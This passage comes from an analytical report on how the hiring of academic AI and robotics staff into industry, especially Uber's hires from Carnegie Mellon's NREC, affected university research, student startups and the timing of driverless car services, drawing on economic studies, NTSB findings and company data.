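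Whittaker agreed with much of this, saying he had not spent a lifetime on robotics "for it to gather dust in a basement". The two views are compatible, since companies can quickly turn existing research into products while the supply of new research slowly shrinks. Mahoney's worry about founders seems mistaken in the case of self-driving cars, given the many spin-offs from Google and Uber.

Le Goues, who credited the field's success to decades of public funding, worried more about students than about professors leaving one at a time. An undergraduate could earn $15 an hour on a summer research project, or about $7,200 for twelve full weeks. An intern at Facebook could earn $20,000 and perhaps get an offer of a permanent job at over $100,000. Students who never tried research were unlikely to consider it as a career, and their applications to graduate school would be weak.

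### Counting the professors who left

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) tested whether the departure of artificial intelligence (AI) professors for industry affected how many of their universities' graduates founded AI startups. They counted departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The study covered AI in general, including robotics and autonomous driving.

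Researchers searched LinkedIn for AI professors by job title and research topic, and also looked up 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. After removing people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, they had 4,086 profiles. Of these professors, 211 had joined or founded a company, including 141 who left their universities completely and 70 who kept a university post. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Carnegie Mellon lost the most, with 16 departures, all of them tenured professors.

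The true number is probably higher. Gofman and Jin checked their list against the websites of four universities and found that it included about 70% of the eligible professors. If the missing 30% left at the same rate, the total would be about 300, but they may have left at a lower rate, because professors who join companies are probably more likely to have a LinkedIn profile.

### The effect on graduates' startups

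Stanford produces more founders than most universities whether or not its professors leave, so a simple comparison between universities would be misleading. Gofman and Jin instead asked whether a university produced fewer founders than was normal for it after losing professors, allowing for changes that affected all universities in the same year. For graduates of 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, they estimated

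ln(1 + F) = u + y + βD + cR

where F is the number of a year's graduates who later founded AI startups, u is a constant for each university, y is a constant for each graduation year and R is the ranking of the computer science department. D is the share of the university's AI professors who left per year, averaged over several years before the students graduated.

The clearest result was for tenured professors who left four to six years before graduation, where β was −3.9. The standard deviation of D was 0.012, equivalent to a university with 28 AI professors losing one of them over three years. An increase in D of that size corresponds to a fall of nearly 5%. Departures of untenured professors had no detectable effect.

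Because the equation uses 1 + F, the 5% applies to the number of founders plus one. The average university had only 0.67 AI founders per graduating year, so it would lose about 0.08 of a founder a year, or one every thirteen years. A university with ten founders a year would lose about one every two years. But the average university had only seven AI professors, and losing one of them is four times as large a change in D. By the same equation, it would then have almost 0.3 fewer founders per year, a large drop from 0.67.

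The startups that were founded also raised less early funding. The same typical variation in departures was associated with a 20% drop, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million. This estimate is based on only 238 founder-startup pairs.

Gofman and Jin think the students learned less. The effect on the number of founders was largest when the departing professors worked on deep learning, then the newest and most specialised part of the field, and when they came from a top-ten computer science department. It was also clear among founders with master's degrees and doctorates but not among those with only a bachelor's degree, who would have taken less advanced courses. A loss of general skills such as leadership would not follow this pattern.

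### Other explanations

Gofman and Jin found that universities that had lost professors attracted as many good doctoral students as before. They counted as good the 424 students they identified who had won prestigious fellowships early in their doctoral studies.

Lost introductions to local investors don't seem to explain the effect of the departures on student founders. If they did, founders who stayed in the same city should have suffered most, but departures had a larger effect on the 87% who started their companies elsewhere. Professors hiring the best students themselves doesn't seem to explain it either. Recent departures should then have mattered most, because those professors knew the current students, but earlier departures mattered more. The money raised by the professors' own startups also had no clear relation to how many students founded companies.

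It is harder to rule out other problems at the same universities. A general decline should also have affected startups in other areas of information technology, where Gofman and Jin found no statistically significant effect. But for tenured professors who left four to six years before graduation, the estimated fall in these other startups was about three-quarters as large as the fall in AI startups, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The results on funding are more convincing because the estimate for other startups was close to zero.

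Gofman and Jin treat a departure four to six years before graduation as one that happened before the student enrolled. That is right for master's students, whose courses last a year or two, but many doctoral students would already have been in their first or second year. Some may have lost their adviser. Whether or not they did, these students would have learned less from the professor who left.

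### Part-time appointments and replacements

Gofman (2021) reported in *The AI brain drain* that letting a professor work for a company and keep her university post led to worse outcomes for student startups than her complete departure. A professor with two jobs has less time for students, and the university can't hire a full-time replacement while she holds the position. However, the most prominent professors were also the most likely to keep a university post, so their students may have suffered because they lost a better teacher's time.

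Gofman also found that the effect on startups depended on who replaced the departing professor. He could not measure any effect when the replacement had similar credentials, but the harm was greater when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. He gave no figures for the findings on part-time work or replacements, and the full manuscript of July 2022 has no separate estimate for part-time professors, so both findings deserve less confidence than the main result.

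Universities still make such arrangements. In 2026 several well-known economists joined Google and Anthropic while on leave from their universities, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

### How far this applies to NREC

Most of the people Uber hired from NREC would not appear in Gofman and Jin's data, which exclude research, adjunct and clinical professors, as well as engineers without a professor's title. Uber accounts for only six of the 211 departures they recorded from all universities over fifteen years, although it hired about 40 people from NREC within weeks.

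NREC's engineers mostly built machines for clients, so each departure probably hurt students less than the loss of a tenured professor. But Tony Stentz, NREC's director, had also been one of Sofman's advisers at Carnegie Mellon. Sofman went on to found a robotics company, so Stentz's move to Uber may have deprived later students of similar help. The university also lost contracts when the engineers left, a loss that Gofman and Jin did not try to measure.

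The findings about part-time work and replacements may apply more directly, since some of NREC's departing engineers stayed part-time for a while. Hiring replacements should have helped NREC if they were as experienced as the people it had lost.

### Pay, and who moves to industry

Gofman and Jin could see where professors went but not what they earned. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) obtained earnings data by linking researchers' publications to confidential US Census employment records. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI than in any other field, which gave them 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021. The employment records also let them follow researchers who stopped publishing, which a study based only on papers could not do.

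The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $595,000 a year in 2001 and at least $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. The same threshold in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from about $294,000 to over $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out stock options that employees have not yet exercised.

The average pay gap between industry and universities was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and about $93,000 in universities, though the university figure includes some doctoral students. Women averaged less in both, at about $113,000 and $77,000. Pay for self-driving engineers was similarly uneven.

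Younger researchers were the most likely to leave. About 4.4% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry in 2010, and 6.6% in 2021. Some 70% of those who moved, at any age, were still in industry within five years. From 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, more young researchers went to large companies at least 20 years old. The annual rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed level. (Google itself turned 20 in 2018, so some of this increase may only reflect its reclassification as an old company. But if that were the whole explanation, moves to other employers should have fallen.)

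By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Most of the self-driving deals happened before 2017, so Uber and its rivals were early in a competition that later grew much larger.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities, so both groups had chosen to change jobs. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have at another university, obtaining more than six times as many patents, and earning 63% more. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes it more likely that moving to industry caused the differences.

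A patent publishes an invention but lets the owner stop others from using it. Neither count includes what companies keep as trade secrets.

### Doctoral students

The best recent evidence on Le Goues's concern is about doctoral graduates, who are a few years older than the undergraduates she had in mind. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 people who had written computer science papers to their online career profiles. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. The share at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11%. That rise accounts for less than half of the fall, so most of the people who might once have stayed in academia went somewhere other than these six companies.

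Large companies also use academic papers to decide whom to hire. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues used these reports to compare about 18,000 people who first submitted papers between 2017 and 2020. They matched accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar ratings, backgrounds and careers, so that the main remaining difference was whether their papers were accepted.

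Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Male students became more likely to join one of these companies, while female students became more likely to get a tenure-track job.

The companies recruit people before they can become the next generation of professors, which supports Le Goues's point. But this recruiting also gives students who want to work at Google a reason to publish good research first, and universities benefit from that work while the students stay.

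Five years after researchers joined one of the companies, their publication output was down about 57% compared with that of people who took tenure-track posts. AI papers fell by 46% and papers on other areas of computer science by 65%. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 others a year as a result.

They are rightly cautious about these totals. Researchers who later joined the companies had been publishing more and more beforehand, perhaps because they wanted to be hired, and might not have kept up that pace anywhere. If their output would have kept rising, the loss is larger than the estimate. The missing papers may not have been the important ones, since the researchers who moved produced more highly cited AI papers than before, though fewer in other areas.

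### Secrecy and the SCHAFT robot

In 2015 Popular Science reported that Uber was asking its new robotics staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and that the eight robotics companies Google bought in late 2013 had immediately stopped discussing their research. An engineer who might once have described a failed method at a conference could now be sued for doing so. Such agreements are routine in industry, though, and NREC's clients presumably wanted some of their projects kept private too.

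The magazine's main example was SCHAFT, a Japanese company whose humanoid robot won the first round of DARPA's contest for disaster-response robots in December 2013. It reported that Google, the new owner, pulled SCHAFT out in early 2014, but in March SCHAFT only stopped taking DARPA's money and remained in the contest, according to DARPA's *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* (2014). In June, DARPA (2014) announced that the team had dropped out to work on its first commercial product.

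Secrecy may not have been the reason for the first step. IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that Google didn't want military funding. Although the public contest lost its best robot, SCHAFT's decision freed money for other teams and let three more into the final, including KAIST of South Korea, which won in 2015.

SCHAFT fared worse. Google tried to sell it to the Japanese company SoftBank, but the deal reportedly collapsed because one or more employees refused to go. Google closed the unit in November 2018, and by then the public had seen little of its robots for some time, according to Engadget's *Google is shutting down its SCHAFT robotics unit* (2018). Mahoney had feared a similar outcome, in which a talented team would leave the research community without putting a product on the market.

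### Driving data that companies released

Self-driving companies later became more open, at least with their data. In August 2019 Waymo released recordings from its cars' sensors for researchers to use for free. In *Waymo releases self-driving data set to research community*, Symonds (2019) called the release unprecedented, although academic researchers had published a smaller collection, KITTI, in 2012. KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and researchers everywhere used it to test their methods. Raquel Urtasun, who later founded Waabi, was one of its three authors. Another company, nuTonomy, produced the widely used nuScenes dataset.

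Such data is valuable to a university because collecting it requires cars, sensors and people to label the recordings. A doctoral student can use Waymo's recordings to test a new way of detecting pedestrians without owning a car. But the recordings don't show how Waymo's own software drives or which methods its engineers tried and abandoned. According to Waymo, the licence also restricts who may receive copies and allows only non-commercial use, so a competing startup can't simply build a product from the data.

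Waymo has continued to add to the dataset. In 2025 it released recordings for training a single neural network to handle the whole driving task. It held no formal research contests in 2026, though researchers can still submit results to its public rankings (Waymo's *Challenges*).

Driving data has always come from academic groups as well as companies. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers published between 2012 and 2026 that introduced new datasets of real driving, many of them from academic groups. These datasets cover nearly 50 countries, yet most research relies on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's data, which come from a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Smaller datasets are hard to find and use different formats, and their download links often stop working when students graduate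 or grants end.

That leaves academic research with some of the same blind spots as the companies. Yoo and colleagues tried a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, on neglected recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe. It misread traffic lights and struggled with unpredictable road users. They give a few examples but no failure rates, so we can't tell how often the model goes wrong, though the examples suggest that the unused recordings contain situations worth studying. Companies have begun to widen their coverage, and the chipmaker Nvidia has released data from 25 countries, but a company has little commercial reason to record roads where it never expects to operate.

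### Papers on autonomous driving

Research output on self-driving vehicles grew while the competition for engineers was at its height, which suggests that hiring did not cause a research drought. *Mapping Two Decades of Autonomous Vehicle Research* analysed 4,645 papers published between 1998 and 2017, and more than half appeared in the last three years of that period. Educational institutions carried out 87.7% of the studies, which leaves about 570 for companies and everyone else. The paper also found relatively little collaboration or knowledge sharing between universities and industry.

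These numbers rule out an immediate shortage of papers, but they can't show whether researchers would have published more or better papers if fewer people had left. They also stop in 2017, before many students who lost a teacher in 2015 would have finished their doctorates. And they cover all research on autonomous vehicles, including urban and social questions that few of Uber's recruits would have studied.

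Companies publish some of their work. By June 2026 Waymo listed 87 publications on its research site, including *PVTransformer* (2024), which describes a method for detecting objects in three dimensions. That is a respectable number for a company with commercial secrets, but small compared with the thousands of papers from universities.

The Chicago data give a rough idea for AI as a whole, but no comparable count for autonomous driving covers the years since 2017. Between about 2000 and 2020, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, even though its share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points. By the end of that period, universities still produced about two-thirds of the papers with about a third of the researchers.

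## Did the hired teams bring driverless service sooner?

A company that hires a rival's engineers may launch its own driverless service sooner but delay the rival's. The public can first ride in a driverless car when the first company launches, whichever company that is. Suppose, with invented dates, that Google would launch in 2020 and Uber in 2026. If Uber hires some of Google's engineers, and this moves its own launch up to 2024 but delays Google's to 2021, the public waits a year longer for its first driverless ride.

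Passengers also benefit when a second company starts competing on price, so Uber's launch date would have mattered even if Google had launched first. But Uber never launched a driverless service with its own technology.

### Uber's road tests

In September 2016, nineteen months after NREC's engineers resigned, Uber began giving the public rides in Pittsburgh with a safety driver at the wheel. The cars were Ford Fusions fitted with Uber's own technology, according to Business Insider's *Here's what happens when a self-driving Uber fails*. Google had started its project in 2009 and did not begin regular public trials until 2017. This comparison overstates Uber's speed, because Google had to work out much of what Uber's recruits already knew, and sensors had improved in the meantime. Still, a company with no robotics laboratory could hardly have put passengers in prototypes so quickly without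 hiring an existing team.

But Chris Urmson had called this part of the work comparatively easy. In December 2016 Uber took its cars to San Francisco, where they ran red lights. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) recounts that Uber first blamed a human driver, but it emerged in February 2017 that the self-driving system was at fault. Uber had no state permit for the tests and had to leave the city.

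Recode then obtained Uber's internal figures on how often safety drivers took control. In the week ending 8 March 2017, they did so once every 0.8 miles, slightly more often than the once every 0.9 miles of late January (Morris, 2017, *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*). If a driver is equally likely to take over on every mile, the chance of completing a four-mile ride without a takeover is e^(−4/0.8), or about one in 150.

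Waymo reported one intervention every 5,128 miles in California in 2016. That is more than 6,000 times Uber's distance, but the two companies counted different things. California asks for interventions that involve a failure or a safety concern, while Uber's count could include cars handing back control near the end of a trip, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US Department of Transportation, also warned against judging the programme by one week. Even if nine in ten of Uber's interventions were routine, its cars would have had a real problem every eight miles.

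Uber had expected much more. Nina Qi had forecast 295,000 driverless trips for 2017, or about 5,700 a week. In the week covered by the leaked figures, Uber's cars in Arizona made 128 trips with passengers, all with safety drivers, according to BuzzFeed News. Uber was also carrying passengers in Pittsburgh, but Jeong reported that, as far as Qi knew, none of its trips that year were fully autonomous.

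### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her the whole time but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, gentle braking could not prevent one, and Uber had designed the system to leave hard emergency braking to the safety driver. The driver had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before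 the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's distraction. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and not doing enough to keep them from becoming complacent, and it traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more test cars on the road, and it rarely checked the videos of drivers at work. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

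Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees at the time but no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The NTSB noted that the unit lacked staff with a background in safety management. Uber had competed hard for people who could build a self-driving car, but it also needed people who knew how to test one safely, and there is no sign that any company was offering millions to hire them.

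Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, warned seven executives and lawyers that the software was dangerous and that the safety drivers lacked proper training, The Information reported.

### Why a strong team built a weak car

In late 2018 Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and read internal emails and meeting notes. Everyone it interviewed said that part of the trouble was a division between the engineers in Pittsburgh and those in San Francisco. The core of the Pittsburgh group was the staff from NREC, including Eric Meyhofer, who had taken over the unit after Anthony Levandowski. The San Francisco engineers regarded the NREC group as academics who had never built a real product. This was rather unfair, because the NREC group had spent years building machines for paying customers. The NREC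 group thought the San Francisco engineers were whiny and ungrateful.

One engineer described teams that duplicated each other's work and didn't know when another team had switched off a feature. Uber had kept the NREC engineers together, which the research on inventors suggests was wise, but knowing one another didn't help them work with people on the other side of the country. By the spring of 2017 the unit also had its third leader in under a year.

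Employees told Business Insider that managers feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve sharply on its own. They said this was for safety, because a car that brakes hard for something that isn't there may cause a crash. But the change also made the ride smoother, and the timing made some colleagues suspicious.

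People who agree to talk anonymously about their employer are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so this account may make the unit look worse than it was. Uber said, for example, that only a few people had received bonuses for hitting milestones and that it had ended the bonuses. But the NTSB found similar failures of oversight, and Uber conceded in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

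### Selling the unit, and relying on partners

At the time of the crash, Uber hoped to offer the public driverless rides by the end of 2018, nine months later, according to The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash*. After the crash, it stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. By July 2020 it had a much more modest goal, seventeen months away, of having a single driverless vehicle on the road in Pittsburgh by the end of 2021. According to a slide from that July, reported by Gizmodo, a prototype would first have to pass 28,778 test cases, and Uber was only 3.9% of the way to working out how to test for readiness.

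That year a manager in the unit told Khosrowshahi in an email that the car "doesn't drive well". The Information reported that after five years and about $2.5 billion, the car could not go more than half a mile without encountering a problem. Uber's published accounts cover only part of that spending. Research spending was $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, including some on flying cars (Carrier Management, 2019).

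In December 2020 Uber gave Aurora its self-driving unit and $400 million in return for 26% of the enlarged company. The unit's employees and outside investors got another 14%. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. At that valuation, the two stakes were worth about $4 billion, or $3.6 billion after subtracting the $400 million Uber put in. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put the unit's value at about $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019. Some 1,200 employees were to join Aurora's 600, but Meyhofer was not among them, according to Crowe (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*.

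Uber's own shares in Aurora were worth $2.6 billion, or $2.2 billion after subtracting the $400 million in cash it put into the company. On paper, Uber had recovered most of the money invested in its self-driving unit, some of which had come from outside investors. The hiring was not a disaster as an investment, but it didn't produce a driverless car for Uber.

Uber gradually gave up the idea that it had to own the technology. In its 2019 stock-market filing, it already predicted a long period of "hybrid autonomy", in which human drivers would do much of the work, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). In March 2025, about 100 of Waymo's cars began carrying Uber's customers in Austin. Uber said in an earnings report that each was completing more trips a day than 99% of the city's human drivers (quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Waymo Autonomous Vehicles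 Outperforming 99% of Human Drivers in Austin*). Uber's first driverless rides on this scale in the United States therefore came from Waymo, the rival it had tried to catch up with by hiring.

By 2026 Uber also had agreements with Baidu for Dubai, Wayve for London and Avride for Dallas. It had invested up to $1.25 billion in the carmaker Rivian for as many as 50,000 robotaxis, the first due in 2028, and planned to offer rides in San Francisco by the end of 2026 in Lucid cars with Nuro's software (Electrek). Uber now gets working cars from its partners, but the strategy is expensive. In August 2026 it pledged more than $10 billion to it, about four times what it had reportedly spent on its own unit.

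### Google after the departures

Google lost Levandowski in January 2016 and Urmson that August. That year its safety drivers in California intervened 0.2 times per 1,000 miles, down 75% from 0.8 in 2015, according to TechRadar's *The most reliable self-driving cars belong to Alphabet's Waymo*. The project clearly did not stall, but much of that improvement must have come from work that people did before they left, and the loss of a good designer may not show up in test results for several years.

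In the summer of 2019, Waymo began carrying a few hundred selected customers in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody at the wheel, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). The customers had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). Earlier that year, only 5 to 10% of its rides had been fully driverless.

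Waymo's driverless service still came later than Google had hoped. In 2012 Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, but Waymo took eight. Departures could explain some of the delay, but over-optimism probably explains more, since Uber, GM and Tesla also missed their targets, including in years when they were gaining staff. Google also kept a good deal of its experience. Dmitri Dolgov, for example, stayed throughout and became Waymo's co-chief executive in 2021.

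Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50% more than a year earlier.

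At the start of that month Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo service after those openings. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, perhaps because two of the cities are in the same one. Access was gradual at first, but from 14 October anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

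Waymo's problems by then had little to do with a shortage of veteran engineers. Between July and September 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Rides fell by 3% after it stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its collision rate, which counts any contact, however slight, was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data.

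### Six other companies

| Company | Founded | Main sources of early staff | First driverless service | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2003 | Its own car engineers and outside recruits | Passengers in Austin, June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat | Runs robotaxis and sells driver-assistance software |
| Cruise | 2013 | Startup engineers, later GM | Passengers in San Francisco, 2022 | GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
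| Zoox | 2014 | Stanford, later Apple and others | Passengers in Las Vegas, 2025 | Belongs to Amazon |
| Nuro | 2016 | Google | Groceries in Arizona, December 2018 | Supplies driving software, including for Uber's planned robotaxis |
| Argo AI | 2016 | Google, Uber, NREC and Ford | None open to the public | Closed in October 2022 |
| Aurora | 2017 | Google, Tesla and Uber | Freight in Texas, spring 2025 | Runs driverless trucks |

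Cruise was the first company to follow Waymo into driverless service, although its founders had not come from Google or NREC. Argo and Aurora had more experienced founders, which suggests that such experience was not the main thing a company needed. In 2017 Cruise's safety drivers intervened once every 1,214 miles in California, a distant second to Waymo, and its cars had 22 minor collisions that year (The Robot Report). The Information later reported that Cruise's cars often swerved or hesitated, sometimes because they mistook a roadside bush for an obstacle in their path.

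Cruise launched anyway, but its lead over the others did not last. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM ended the project fourteen months later. Because the service didn't survive, its early launch date is a poor measure of the team's quality.

Nuro and Aurora are better evidence that engineers changing companies helped. Two people who had left Google founded Nuro, and its small vehicles were delivering groceries with nobody aboard almost two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. But carrying groceries is much easier, because a slow vehicle with no passengers can stop when it meets a situation it can't handle. Waymo also worked on trucks but set them aside in 2023, and two years later Aurora was running driverless trucks on a Texas highway.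 Aurora had absorbed most of Uber's self-driving unit by then, so some of the people Uber hired from NREC may have contributed to a driverless service, though nobody outside Aurora knows how much of Uber's work it used.

### What else set the pace

Companies had to show that their cars were safe, which takes many miles of driving however good the engineers are. Traffic in the United States kills about 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the probability of their driving 250 million miles without a death would be e^(−1.2 × 2.5), or about 5%. So a company would need about that many miles without a death to be reasonably confident, from deaths alone, that its cars were safer than average.

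This would take almost 2,000 years at the rate Cruise drove in California in 2017, when it covered 127,516 miles, and less than two years at the rate Waymo drove there between July and September 2026, when it covered 33.3 million. Companies can learn sooner from less serious crashes, which are more common, and from simulation. But even a team of only veterans can't produce the evidence without a large fleet, and a company can't responsibly run a large driverless fleet until it has some evidence. This is one reason growth from a few hundred riders to hundreds of thousands took years.

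Driving more miles also reveals situations that engineers hadn't thought of. Levandowski had this in mind when he urged Larry Page to put 1,000 cars on the road. Uber wanted more test cars for much the same reason, and it got them partly by removing the second person from each car.

Hardware took several attempts as well. Steve Mahan's solo ride in 2015 was in Firefly, a small prototype without a steering wheel. Waymo says the fourth-generation system it used for paid driverless rides in Phoenix was significantly more sophisticated and could handle high-speed roads. Engineers had to design, build and test each generation before they could fix its faults in the next.

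All of this requires an owner that can lose money for a long time. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's group of smaller businesses, which includes Waymo, brought in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarterly loss was more than four-fifths of what Uber reportedly spent on its self-driving unit in five years. Not all of the loss was Waymo's, and running a service in 14 cities costs more than testing prototypes. But Uber was already losing large amounts on its main business and preparing to go public, so it could not easily wait for a distant return. Ford stopped funding Argo, and GM stopped funding Cruise, while both self-driving companies still employed many experienced engineers.

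Regulators sometimes directly decided when a service could open. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that Waymo received final approval for San Diego in August 2026 and began opening the service there on 1 September. Its cars must have been ready before the permit came. Arizona left companies largely alone, which helped Waymo start in the Phoenix suburbs and let Uber keep testing a system that needed constant help.

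Machine learning also improved throughout the period, and much of the progress came from published research. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Waymo later used it to detect objects. Any self-driving company could do the same without hiring those researchers. These advances probably helped teams with large amounts of driving data most, but nobody has separated their effect on launch dates from that of other changes.

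### Did rivals push Google to launch?

The engineers who changed companies may have mattered more because they frightened Google than because of what they built. On this view, Google's research project had no urgent need to make money until Uber, GM and others had credible teams. Google then had to turn it into a business, and investors who saw the competition put money into the whole field. Waymo wrote in *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017) that competition "pushes everyone to develop better, safer and more affordable technology". Waymo was suing a competitor, so it had reason to sound as if it welcomed competition, but the claim is plausible.

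If it is right, Google's main decisions should follow its rivals' moves.

| Date | Rivals | Google and Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | | Google unveils Firefly |
| February 2015 | NREC's engineers resign to join Uber | Urmson complains that Google has "stopped playing to win" |
| September 2015 | | John Krafcik joins to lead the project |
| October 2015 | | Mahan rides alone on public roads |
| March 2016 | GM agrees to buy Cruise | |
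| August–September 2016 | Uber buys Otto and starts its Pittsburgh pilot | |
| December 2016 | | The project becomes Waymo |
| March 2018 | Uber stops testing after the Tempe crash | |
| December 2018 | Uber resumes limited testing | Waymo starts a paid service with safety drivers |
| Summer 2019 | | Selected customers ride without safety drivers |
| October 2020 | | The driverless service opens to the public |
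| December 2020 | Uber sells its unit | |

Some of the dates fit the idea that competition from Uber pushed Google to move faster. Google appointed an experienced car executive seven months after Uber hired from NREC, and made Waymo a separate company three months after Uber began its pilot. Google's internal emails from these years leave little doubt that its leaders were worried about losing their lead.

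Other dates are harder to reconcile with the theory. Google showed a car without a steering wheel months before Uber hired anyone from NREC, so it probably already had commercial ambitions. At that stage Uber was responding to Google, since Uber's Jeff Holden had begun looking for a team in early 2014 to match Google's.

Uber was also at its weakest as a rival in the two and a half years before Waymo's public launch, though Waymo still faced competition from Cruise. According to The Information, Waymo concentrated on the relatively easy suburbs around Phoenix to be first with a driverless service. This account is the most direct evidence that rivalry affected the launch. It suggests that Waymo launched sooner because rivalry led it to choose an easier place, but gives no reason to think that rivalry made its software improve faster.

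Waymo began charging for rides in December 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel, and took another 22 months, until October 2020, to remove the driver from a service open to everyone. That gap also makes me-too launches look less important. Competition may well have influenced when Waymo started charging, since it could do so at any time with a safety driver in the car. But competition can't make a car safe enough to drive alone unless it leads the company to spend more or work better.

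Outside investment can't have had much to do with Waymo's first public launch, unless the excitement among investors persuaded Alphabet to spend more on Waymo beforehand. Investors put billions into self-driving companies after 2015, but Waymo raised its first money from outside Alphabet in March 2020, only seven months before the launch. That money may have helped it to expand later.

Google's rivals did not necessarily need to poach engineers to compete. GM, which bought a company that few Google veterans had joined, eventually worried Waymo more than Uber did. Poaching did give Uber a credible programme about a year and a half after the NREC hire, much sooner than if it had trained its own people. So if rivalry sped Google up, poaching contributed to the pressure in 2015 and 2016, but rather less to what happened afterwards.

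### Did poaching cause delay?

The lawsuit with Waymo probably distracted Uber's managers for months without changing the outcome of its self-driving program. Judge Alsup let Uber's engineers, except Levandowski, continue their work. The settlement cost about $245 million in shares, according to Fortune (2018), or roughly half of the self-driving unit's research spending that year. Because Uber paid in shares, this did not directly reduce what it could spend on the car. An expert's later findings might have forced Uber to redesign some software, but by 2019 the car had worse problems.

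Changes in leadership and staff seem to have done more damage. Uber put Levandowski in charge of the people it had hired from NREC, then fired him, and several of the unit's most experienced engineers left to found competitors. Morris mentions high turnover among the unit's engineers. Each departure took away some of the shared experience Uber had paid for. Google also lost people, but more gradually and from a larger team.

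Uber's haste did the most harm. It planned to launch a driverless service in 2018, although its car often couldn't recognise objects in front of it or predict how they would move. It reduced the crew in each car so that it could test more, and after the crash it couldn't test on public roads for nine months. Business Insider's sources also blamed bonuses that rewarded reaching milestones quickly. Uber had also used milestone payments to buy Otto.

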